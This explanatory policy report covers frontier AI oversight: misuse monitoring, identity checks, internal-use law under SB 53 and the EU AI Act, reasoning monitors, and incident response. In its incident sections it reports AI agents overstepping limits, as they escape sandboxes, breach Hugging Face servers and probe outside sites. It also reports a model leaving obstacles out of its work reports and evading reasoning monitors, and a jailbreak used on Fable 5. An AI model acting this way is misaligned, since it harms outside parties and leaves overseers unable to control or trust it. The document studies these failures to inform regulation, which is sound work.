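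Chen and colleagues offer two reasons for the gap. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many monitors were adapted from tools designed for other software. Both the services and the monitors may have improved since early 2024, and the data come from one company, so the 38.3% is not a reliable estimate of the share of AI harms that monitoring misses today. That share could be higher, because a customer whose service goes down will complain, but a job applicant whom a model ranks unfairly may never find out.

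### Identity checks on customers

If abusers hide behind false accounts, a developer can ask customers to prove who they are. Banks have long had to do this to prevent money laundering. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for identification before they could use "certain capabilities", according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company accepts a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card with a photo, but not a scan or digital copy. An outside firm, Persona, processes the documents, while Anthropic decides how Persona may use them and how long it may keep them.

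Anthropic requires identity checks of only some users. It says that signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, can trigger a check, and that it bans accounts that fail. When ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* appeared, Anthropic had not said how many users would face a check.

A check like this raises the cost of running many accounts. Suppose a false identity good enough to pass costs $100. Replacing the 5,380 accounts in the Moonshot case would then cost $538,000, which is too much for a petty swindler but not for a large company or a state. The check would not stop someone from using a stolen API key, because the key's owner has already passed it. Nor does it identify the users of a customer's app. To identify them, developers would have to require resellers to know their own customers, and audit some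 of the resellers.

The privacy objection is stronger for identity checks than for classifiers. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and an identity check links those conversations to a passport. If someone stole the linked records, the harm would be much worse than if they stole the conversations or the passports alone. ID Tech Wire reports similar worries among privacy advocates about AI platforms that collect identity data from millions of users. A developer could reduce the risk by having the outside firm keep the documents and send back only a yes or no. It could also limit checks to the few capabilities that can do serious damage, and to customers who buy in bulk.

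Governments can demand any data a developer keeps, though Anthropic has so far received few such demands. Between July and December 2025, it received two legal demands for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and supplied data in both cases. It also received 20 demands for other records, such as account details, and supplied data in seven cases. The number of demands will probably rise as more people use chatbots, which is a good reason for developers to keep less data.

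### Counting ordinary use

Monitoring for misuse reveals little about who depends on a model. A regulator who learns that a model gives wrong answers about drug interactions needs to know how many clinics use it and whether they have an alternative. The developer's logs contain part of the answer, but people don't want its staff to read millions of medical conversations to find it.

In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a method of monitoring use that avoids most human reading of conversations. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title, such as "explaining blood test results". The system then discards groups with too few users or conversations and checks the rest for any remaining private information. Analysts see the groups and their sizes but not the conversations.

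Since February 2025, Anthropic has used this approach for its Economic Index, a series of reports that match conversations to occupational tasks. Later editions added business traffic through the API and comparisons between countries. In 2025, OpenAI published a comparable study of ChatGPT, which used automated classifiers to sort messages so that researchers did not have to read them.

The method's design limits what it can show. If the minimum group size is 50 accounts, a use that 30 hospitals share will be left out of the results, however important it is. The ten malicious conversations in the earlier example would be left out too, though Anthropic has used a version of the method to find networks of accounts that send nearly identical requests. A model also does the summarising and sorting, so its mistakes become errors in the statistics. Customers with zero data retention or a cloud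 contract may be missing entirely. These customers are often banks, hospitals and public agencies, which a regulator would most want to count.

Developers publish these figures voluntarily and choose the categories themselves. The law requires them to publish very little. Bommasani and colleagues list downstream impacts among the areas where the public lacks information. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe a frontier model's intended uses, which may differ from its actual uses. In Europe, the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires reports on content moderation, such as Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). That report covers only certain features of the Claude chat product and excludes the API, so it would not show, for example, whether a thousand clinics had built a model into their software.

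Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must keep monitoring a model after release, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026). They can collect user feedback, talk to the people a model affects and gather information about breaches. They must then decide whether the findings call for an update to the Model Report, the document in which they explain a model's risks to the AI Office. They must also give several independent evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning.

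All of this is meant to help assess systemic risk. The Code does not list usage figures that developers must submit. The AI Office can demand information from a developer, but it will get little usage data if the developer never collected it.

Several researchers want governments to collect the data routinely. Röttger and colleagues propose monthly user counts, which would show how many people use a model but not what they use it for. Merlin Stein and two co-authors, in a 2024 paper that Sidhu and colleagues cite, would go further and have governments combine information on how businesses integrate and use models, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and effects follow. With all three kinds of information, an official could tell whether complaints about a model were rising faster than its use.

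Companies can fairly object that such data are commercially valuable. A list of a developer's largest customers would help its rivals, and monthly volumes by industry would let investors guess its revenue. But most of the objection concerns publication, and a regulator can keep the data confidential, as bank supervisors already do with far more sensitive figures. The regulator could also ask for ranges, such as "between 100 and 500 hospitals", and release totals for the whole industry a year later. The objection is stronger if the regulator is a small agency with poor computer security, since a leak would expose every developer at once.

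Privacy is less of an obstacle to compiling these statistics than to searching for abusers, because a regulator does not need conversations or individuals' names. The exception is statistics about small groups, since a report that one clinic in a small town uses a model for psychiatric notes reveals something about every patient there.

A workable start would be for developers and cloud companies to file a short confidential report, perhaps every six months, with the customer figures that a reach test would need, broken down by essential sector. The totals would be approximate because some customers buy through two channels and would be counted twice.

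### What is possible with open weights

None of the pipeline works on a copy of a model that someone runs on their own computer. But many people use open models through a hosting company because they lack the hardware to run them. The host receives their requests and can run the same classifiers and investigations as any developer. SB 53 does not require a host to do this if it has not trained a frontier model. A customer who dislikes one host's rules can also move to another host or download the weights.

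The developer can still look for public evidence of how a released model is used. Criminals discuss models on forums, security firms find AI-written code in malware, and software repositories show which products use which model. Some developers also mark a model's output. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Nvidia states that its models embed watermarks that let people trace text or images back to the model. Watermarks help trace output from careless users, but someone who controls the software can often turn the watermark off, and rewriting a text may erase it.

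A signatory of the Code that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk must still monitor the model, and must rely largely on such methods. It should therefore do more of its testing before release, including on copies that testers have modified to stop refusing requests.

The Zhipu case suggests that monitoring closed models is useful even if an abuser can switch to an open one. The monitored company's safeguards drove the abuser to a weaker model, which is a disadvantage for someone attempting a difficult attack. That disadvantage will shrink if open models get closer to the best closed ones.

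## Models used and tested inside the developer

While a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can easily see what it does, but outsiders may see nothing. This is because many duties in frontier laws begin when the developer releases the model.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require a transparency report when a developer makes a frontier model available to others. A signatory of the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office its Model Report before it puts the model on the European market. Suppose a company lets its engineers use a model from the start of February and sells it from the start of July. Under a rule that begins at release, the company can use the model for five months before reporting on it, and it never has to report if it never releases the model. OpenAI had no plans to release the research model that played the largest part in the Hugging Face breach.

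Internal use can also be riskier than customer use. Customers usually get a model trained to refuse some requests, and they reach it through a connection the developer controls. An engineer may give the same model access to the company's source code, its passwords and the computers used to train the next model. Testers sometimes remove the refusals to find out what the model can do. The developer's staff are normally the first to use a new model, so they work with the company's most capable system while the public still has an older one.

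OpenAI reports that it launched tens of thousands of agents in its July hacking experiments and later searched the records of billions of test and training runs for other break-ins. Other developers have had similar failures. Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had guessed credentials that it treated as allowed under the test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that in October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, listed incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations.

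*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that AI companies also say their models do much of the work of AI research. Andrš is particularly concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help, because this would often happen entirely inside a company. A law that applied only at release would not cover the internal model that built the released one.

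### What the American laws require

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to explain in its published safety framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it arranges with the office. New York and Illinois have largely copied California's approach.

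The quarterly summary matters more because the duty to report incidents is narrow. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The summary is therefore the main document from which the state might learn about a similar failure.

These summaries might not provide much information. If OpenAI's followed calendar quarters, the one for April to June would have been due around the start of July. By then its agents had left notes for one another and reached the internet. But the summary covers only the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, so OpenAI would have had no reason to include the May events if it considered them a minor engineering problem.

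Even a frank summary would not have stopped the tests, because SB 53 does not let the office order a developer to change its practices. Officials could still compare successive summaries and ask why a risk the company rated low in March had led to an incident in July.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would require reports on catastrophic risk from internal use, but only from developers above its lowest tier. Its definition of deployment excludes access given mainly for evaluation, so even months of outside testing would not trigger a transparency report. This exclusion is sensible, since developers might otherwise avoid outside testers, but it makes the separate duty to report on internal use more important.

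### The market trigger and the research exemption

The EU's AI Act has no separate rules for internal use. Under Article 2(1)(a), its duties for general-purpose models fall on providers that place such models on the EU market, which ordinarily means supplying them to someone there in the course of business. Three other provisions protect research:

- Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models so as to leave out those that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.
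- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. Putting a system into service means using it for the first time for its intended purpose. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.
- Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development.

Some internal use falls outside these exemptions on an ordinary reading. For example, an engineer who uses an unreleased model to write the company's billing software is using it as a tool, not testing it. But such use does not bring the model under the Act unless the company has also placed it on the market.

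*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of Article 2(1) that would bring internal use within the law, along with the objections to them. One relies on Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign companies when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. Apollo Research explains in its summary of the memorandum that this could apply to a developer that runs a system abroad and gives the output to staff in Europe. On this reading, a Californian company would come under the Act if an engineer in Dublin used code that its unreleased model had written in Oregon. However, the clause refers to AI *systems*, while the duties on systemic risk apply to providers of *models*, so the company might come under the Act without being subject to those duties.

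Recital 97 supports another way for internally used models to fall under the duties. It would exempt a developer that uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties could apply when the processes are essential. For example, a model that writes and maintains the software behind a public chatbot might well be essential to it. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always carry the relevant duties. But a recital cannot override Article 3(63), which excludes research models.

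The Commission seems to accept part of this argument. It told MLex (2026) that internal use, including testing of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic were doing, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". Developers will find it hard to comply with a duty if they learn only after an incident whether it applied.

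### Does the Act cover the summer breaches?

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). He relies on Article 2(8), arguing that an agent that escapes from a test has not been supplied to anyone and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say its developer has put it into service.

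The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, to gather data and check that a system meets the rules. Nobody planned for OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, so the incident was not a test of this kind, even though the agents were loose on the internet. Scannell's reading therefore still holds, though it has the odd result that a careful trial on the public would get more scrutiny than an uncontrolled escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" for agents that leave a controlled environment.

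Commission officials have taken a middle position. According to Bot Mutiny, one official anonymously told Euronews "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, put it slightly differently in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, saying that the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" when a loss of control affects the internal market. The Hugging Face breach would meet either official's condition, since the company operates worldwide and the breach affected customers in the EU.

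This reading depends on whether a model's escape ends the protection of Article 2(8). Its weakness is that the article's test is whether a company has placed a model on the market, and a model can harm a market without being supplied to it. To accept this reading, a court would have to stretch the wording or rely on the Act's general purpose of protecting people from dangerous AI.

The middle position also helps explain why the Hugging Face breach could be reportable when a similar one might not be, as Bastians and Herbosch conclude. If the same agents had broken into a hospital group in Ohio with no European customers, the breach would not have affected the EU market. Which model was involved could matter too. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the breach alongside the internal research model. If Sol was already on sale in the EU at the time, Article 2(8) would not exempt tests of it, because the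 exemption ends once the developer places the model on the market. If only unreleased models had taken part, the Commission could not have used that argument.

The Act exempts research, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The most natural basis for this view is Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. On this broader reading, the breach itself would be evidence that the company had failed to do so, whether or not the victim was in Europe.

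Consistent with this reading, the Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk, including the risk of losing control, run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act places at least one duty on developers before release, since they may have to notify the Commission about a model they have not finished training. But Article 55 covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for research before they reach the market. If a developer later sells a model, the Commission can argue that the earlier work was part of the same lifecycle, but it has no later sale to cite if the model never leaves the company.

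| Reading | Clause on which it turns | Hugging Face breach | Same breach, no effect in the EU | Risky internal use, no escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing is exempt until release | Article 2(8) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| An escape that affects the EU ends the exemption | Article 2(8), read in light of the Act's purpose | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Internal use can amount to market placement | Article 2(1) and recital 97 | Possibly covered | Possibly covered | Possibly covered |
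| Developers must assess risks from development | Article 55, limited by Article 3(63) | Covered if the model counts as general-purpose | Same | Same |

The Commission has supported each of the last three at different times. They are partly compatible if developers have duties throughout a model's life but the Commission acts only after an effect in Europe. Developers would still be unsure what they must do during testing. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. OpenAI may have disagreed with the Commission about what the Act requires during testing, or it may have missed the deadline.

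Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not agreed on what the AI Office may do about a model that its developer is still testing. He traces the problem to the Act's design as product legislation, which assumes that a dangerous product reaches the world when someone sells it. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, have warned of "legislative gaps", according to The New Indian Express. They agree with Scannell that the rules do not cover research and testing, but they want the EU to address this.

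### Reading a model's written reasoning

Preventing an escape depends on the developer's own staff, whatever the law requires. They usually run a test agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that contains only the tools required for the task. Software records the agent's commands and network connections and raises an alarm if, for example, the agent contacts an unapproved address.

These records show what an agent did but often not why. In a hacking test, the assigned work and a real attack can look the same, since both involve scanning servers and trying passwords. Reasoning models provide further evidence because they write out intermediate steps before they act. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents wrote in their reasoning that their actions were probably unauthorised, and then continued. A reviewer who saw only the commands might have mistaken them for part of the test.

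People cannot read all of this text. If 20,000 agents each write 30,000 words a day, reading the resulting 600 million words at 250 words a minute would take 5,000 people working eight-hour days. Developers therefore have a second model read the agents' reasoning alongside their actions and score how suspicious both look. A high score sends the work to a person for review or pauses the agent until someone has checked it.

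Checking every step before an agent takes it can prevent harm but slows the work, so a developer may reserve such checks for risky actions, such as using a new password or connecting to an outside server. Reviewing the other actions afterwards avoids this delay, but it helps only if somebody responds quickly to an alert. OpenAI's agents, for example, found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers the next day.

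Written reasoning is useful but incomplete evidence of how a model reached a decision. A model can act on something it never wrote down, or write an explanation that had little to do with what it did. The text may also become harder to follow as developers change how they train models. If they train a model to avoid suspicious-looking reasoning, it may stop writing such reasoning without changing its behaviour. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms, and the model would seem safer.

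According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It also asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The questions about monitoring and incident numbers are linked, because a developer can count only the incidents it detects. Bot Mutiny reports that independent experts who advise the Commission had told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported.

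In a hypothetical case, a developer plants 200 examples of misbehaviour in its logs to test its monitor. The monitor catches 190 of them when it watches the old model and 150 when it watches the new one, so its detection rate falls from 95% to 75%. If the monitor then finds 40 real incidents with each model, the true totals are probably about 42 for the old model and 53 for the new one, assuming real incidents are as easy to spot as planted ones. A regulator that received only the two counts of 40 would conclude that nothing had changed. Developers could report the detection rate along with the count, and use the same planted examples each time so the figures are comparable.

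### Whether to extend duties inward

Researchers have reason to worry about rules that apply before a model is released. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish models alongside their papers may already be covered by the EU AI Act. They would face the same requirements as Meta or Google without the time, money or expertise to comply. Removing the research exemption altogether would make this problem much worse.

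A compute threshold would exempt nearly all university groups. A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $11 million on H100 chips running at half their peak speed and priced at $2 per chip-hour, and few university groups could pay for one. The objection that reporting is too burdensome is harder to answer for large developers, which may train many experimental versions of a model in a month. A separate report on each would take a lot of staff time and give officials little information. SB 53 avoids this by requiring one summary from the company every quarter, however many models its staff have used.

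A more serious problem is that an honest assessment of internal use might reveal what an unreleased model can do and where the company's containment is weakest, which a competitor or spy would want to know. Filing the assessment confidentially reduces this risk, but someone could still break into the regulator's computers. Confidentiality also prevents outside researchers from checking the quality of the assessment. A developer could give officials its conclusions and the most important evidence, and let them inspect the technical details at its own offices.

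The best argument against imposing duties on developers for their internal models is that they could discourage tests that reveal danger. In July, OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. If every such test exposed a company to fines, it might run fewer tests and know less about its models. Rules should therefore leave developers free to study dangerous capabilities while requiring them to contain the models they study. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission has compared the summer's escapes to a virus leaving a laboratory. Governments let biologists work with dangerous viruses, but they regulate the laboratories before a leak occurs.

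The comparison is an argument against the Commission's middle position of acting only after an escape has affected Europe. Lagodinsky told MLex that the risk arises when the technology becomes available, rather than when the public gets access to it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators spell out which precautions they could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed a safety problem.

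A narrow duty could apply whenever a developer above the compute threshold tests agents with reduced safeguards or gives them access to sensitive internal systems. Before starting, the developer would have to check that the agents could reach only the intended systems, and name someone with the authority to stop the work. The developer could still choose what to study. The duty would have applied to this summer's tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, because OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no internet access and Anthropic had misconfigured its tests.

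## Responding to an incident: restricting, correcting and withdrawing a model

When a developer learns that one of its models is dangerous, it has many options short of switching the model off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out these options and a procedure for choosing among them, adapted from how cybersecurity teams handle break-ins. Later research that builds on this framework includes *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) and the review of incident governance by Sidhu and colleagues.

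### Four stages of a response

The framework divides the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery.

Before anything goes wrong, the developer works out which disasters its model could contribute to, decides what evidence would trigger a response, and writes down who may order each measure. It also agrees with important customers on what they will do if the model becomes unavailable. In one example, the trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to the previous model until it has fixed the problem.

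Monitoring includes deciding whether an alarm is genuine and passing it to someone with the power to act. Execution then starts with containment, which limits the damage, and continues with remediation, which removes the cause. For example, the developer can first ban the person who asked for the pathogen design, then retrain the model so that it won't produce such a design for anyone. Retraining can take weeks. The developer can't take back a design that has already spread online, but can still stop the model from producing another.

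In the recovery stage, the developer tests the repaired model, ideally with outside help, restores the service and finds out why it missed the problem during its preparations. O'Brien and colleagues also advise developers who promise customers a minimum level of service to include exceptions for emergencies. Otherwise a developer might put a dangerous model back online to avoid breaking a contract.

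The plan must also specify who can act without asking permission. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a model starts hijacking its own customers' requests at one in the morning. Software suspends access for all but essential customers once more than 3% of answers are unsatisfactory. By five, the security team has concluded that something is hacking the requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader uses the authority given in the written plan to shut the model down. The paper compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can stop production. But a false alarm that shuts down a widely used model is expensive, so the paper suggests a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for shutdown.

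### From a new filter to a pause in training

The table lists measures roughly from mildest to strongest. It applies to models that customers reach through the developer's servers, and the speeds are estimates for a developer that has prepared.

| Measure | What it stops | How fast it works | Whom it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| New filter | Known kinds of dangerous request or answer | Hours for a simple rule, weeks for a trained classifier | Users whose harmless requests it blocks |
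| Rate limit | Misuse that needs speed or volume | Minutes | Heavy users with legitimate work |
| Account ban | One known abuser | Minutes, once investigators have found the account | Users banned by mistake, or everyone using an app that shares one account |
| Removal of a tool or capability | Whatever depends on it, such as browsing the web | Minutes for a tool, weeks for a capability | Products that need it |
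| Restriction to vetted users | Misuse by anyone not on the list | Hours, if the list already exists | Everyone else, especially small firms |
| Return to an earlier model | Dangers that are new in the latest model | Hours, if the earlier model is still running | Products that rely on the newer model's abilities |
| Full withdrawal | All use through the developer's servers | Hours | All customers and the people they serve |
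| Pause in training | Accidents during training, and further gains in capability | Minutes for one run, longer for all of them | The developer and its researchers |

A filter's mistakes add up when an agent makes many requests to do one job. If a filter blocks one in 200 harmless requests, an agent that makes 100 requests while repairing a program has about a 39% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once.

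A rate limit is most useful against attacks that depend on speed. At three requests a second, an attacker can send 10,000 requests in under an hour. With a limit of 100 an hour, the same number takes more than four days, which gives investigators time to notice. The attacker can get around this by using more accounts, and the limit does nothing if a single answer is enough to cause harm.

Developers can remove a model's tools quickly because they are separate software, but removing knowledge from the model itself is slow and unreliable. O'Brien and colleagues note that the usual training only steers a model away from dangerous answers.

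Restricting the model to vetted users keeps essential services running, but it makes those users' accounts a target for attackers. In another of the paper's cases, the developer rejects this option because attackers could break into those accounts. Returning to an earlier model is safer only if that model doesn't have the same fault, so the developer should test it before moving everyone over.

### Why withdrawal gets harder with time

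Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it posted toxic messages, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it generated false information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few products depended on either model by then, and worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model that many products depend on.

Withdrawing a model can injure people, and the developer has to weigh this against the harm it hopes to prevent. Suppose a clinic receives 2,000 messages a day, uses a model to find the urgent ones, and has enough staff to read 500. An 18-day outage would leave 27,000 messages unread, some of them from patients who need treatment. The developer also has to accept that some customers will switch permanently to a competitor.

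A deployer can reduce the damage from an incident by arranging a fallback in advance. The most convenient fallback is another model that the deployer has already tested with its own instructions and data, since models can respond differently to the same instructions. Choosing a model from another developer helps if one company's entire service becomes unavailable, but it doesn't always protect against a shared fault, because models from different companies make many of the same errors. If a mistake could injure someone, the deployer also needs a fallback without AI. A clinic, for example, might keep a telephone line for urgent cases and arrange for temporary nurses.

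O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing these plans into contracts and contacting safety-critical customers first. Cloud companies would also have to keep a contact list of customers who buy the model through them.

None of these measures can reach a copy of an open-weight model on someone's own computer, and the framework excludes such models because its restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's open model for more safety tests, saying that nobody can recall weights once they are released, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*. An open model can also make a closed one harder to protect. The paper describes a hypothetical case in which attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat a closed model's filters faster than its developer can repair them, until the developer has to withdraw its model.

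### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. Three days later it had to withdraw both because the U.S. Department of Commerce had issued an export-control order, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to keep the models from foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

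The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They had used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including some from its competitors, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. It argued at the time that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people had access to, according to Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?*. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Outsiders could not compare the two sides' evidence, because the government had not published its full technical reasons when Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended* appeared.

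The withdrawal was fast. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to Appwrite. The programmer Willison (2026) had a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute, and the script lost access at 9:59 p.m. He received an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. A programmer at his desk can switch models in a minute, but a business whose product failed that night would have needed someone on duty to read the message, and a product that worked properly with the older model.

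On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) puts the suspension at 19 days. By the time Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. When it blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, so only blocked requests go back to an earlier model.

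Anthropic says that government testers found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the testers were right about the old ones, it is hard to see why the whole model had to be withdrawn while Anthropic fixed a single gap. A temporary filter, even a crude one, might have been enough.

The dispute arose partly because nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A common scale would be useful, but officials should do some of the scoring because the scores will affect these companies'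 own products.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 mostly affected training and internal use, so customers kept the models they already had.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | The container service it used for training, and much tool use by models in its research clusters | It restored a limited service fairly quickly and reviewed the remaining work case by case |
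| July to August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Training resumed after two weeks, but the largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August |
| 20 to 25 September | One training run, then all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October, but not of the model involved in the incident |
| Late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

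OpenAI had also paused access to an internal model before the Hugging Face breach came to light. The model, trained for long tasks, had failed in ways the company's tests had not anticipated, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI built new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access, much as O'Brien and colleagues recommend. It published its account on 20 July, the day it connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI shut down the container service because of that discovery, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

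The August announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), described the two-week pause and introduced a rule for stopping suspicious activity. If monitoring software finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

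On 20 September an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run failed to stop automatically, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. OpenAI stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was of the most serious kind, that was about two hours longer than the August rule allowed.

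OpenAI then said it would end the wider pause only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defences to look for others. These conditions were sensible, but Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) reports that the company did not say how long the pause would last or exactly which models it covered. Sydney von Arx, founder of the safety organisation Nightingale, asked whether OpenAI would find the root cause or patch the gap and restart as soon as possible.

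The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October with internet access blocked, but did not announce this until 23 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says the pause lasted 11 days, which seems to count from the day of the incident. OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, so the wider pause may have lasted less than a week.

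The company found more problems in that time. Its test agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI says it fixed these before restarting. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, they had not verified this.

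OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed much like the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, according to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. The quoted passages do not compare the replacement with GPT-6.1 Astra, so it may still be more honest about its work than that model was.

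On 31 August, Anthropic said that over the summer it had also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

These cases show that developers will sometimes stop valuable work without being ordered to. OpenAI says its new security standards caused great cost and delay. But the company chose the conditions for restarting and decided whether it had met them. The public learned about the October restart three weeks late.

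OpenAI's written rules leave it similar freedom. For a model at its "Critical" cybersecurity level, they call for a halt in development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a matching standard, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). GPT-6 Astra became the first model at that level on 1 September. By late October, OpenAI was selling another, GPT-6.1 Terra, through its API at half the price of its predecessor. This may comply with the rules, since Terra has the protections that OpenAI built for Astra, but OpenAI itself decided that those protections were sufficient. OpenAI has also promised to slow or stop work on any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but there too it decides what counts as sufficient.

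Competition makes pausing harder, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to pause again. This may be harder if its competitors keep training.

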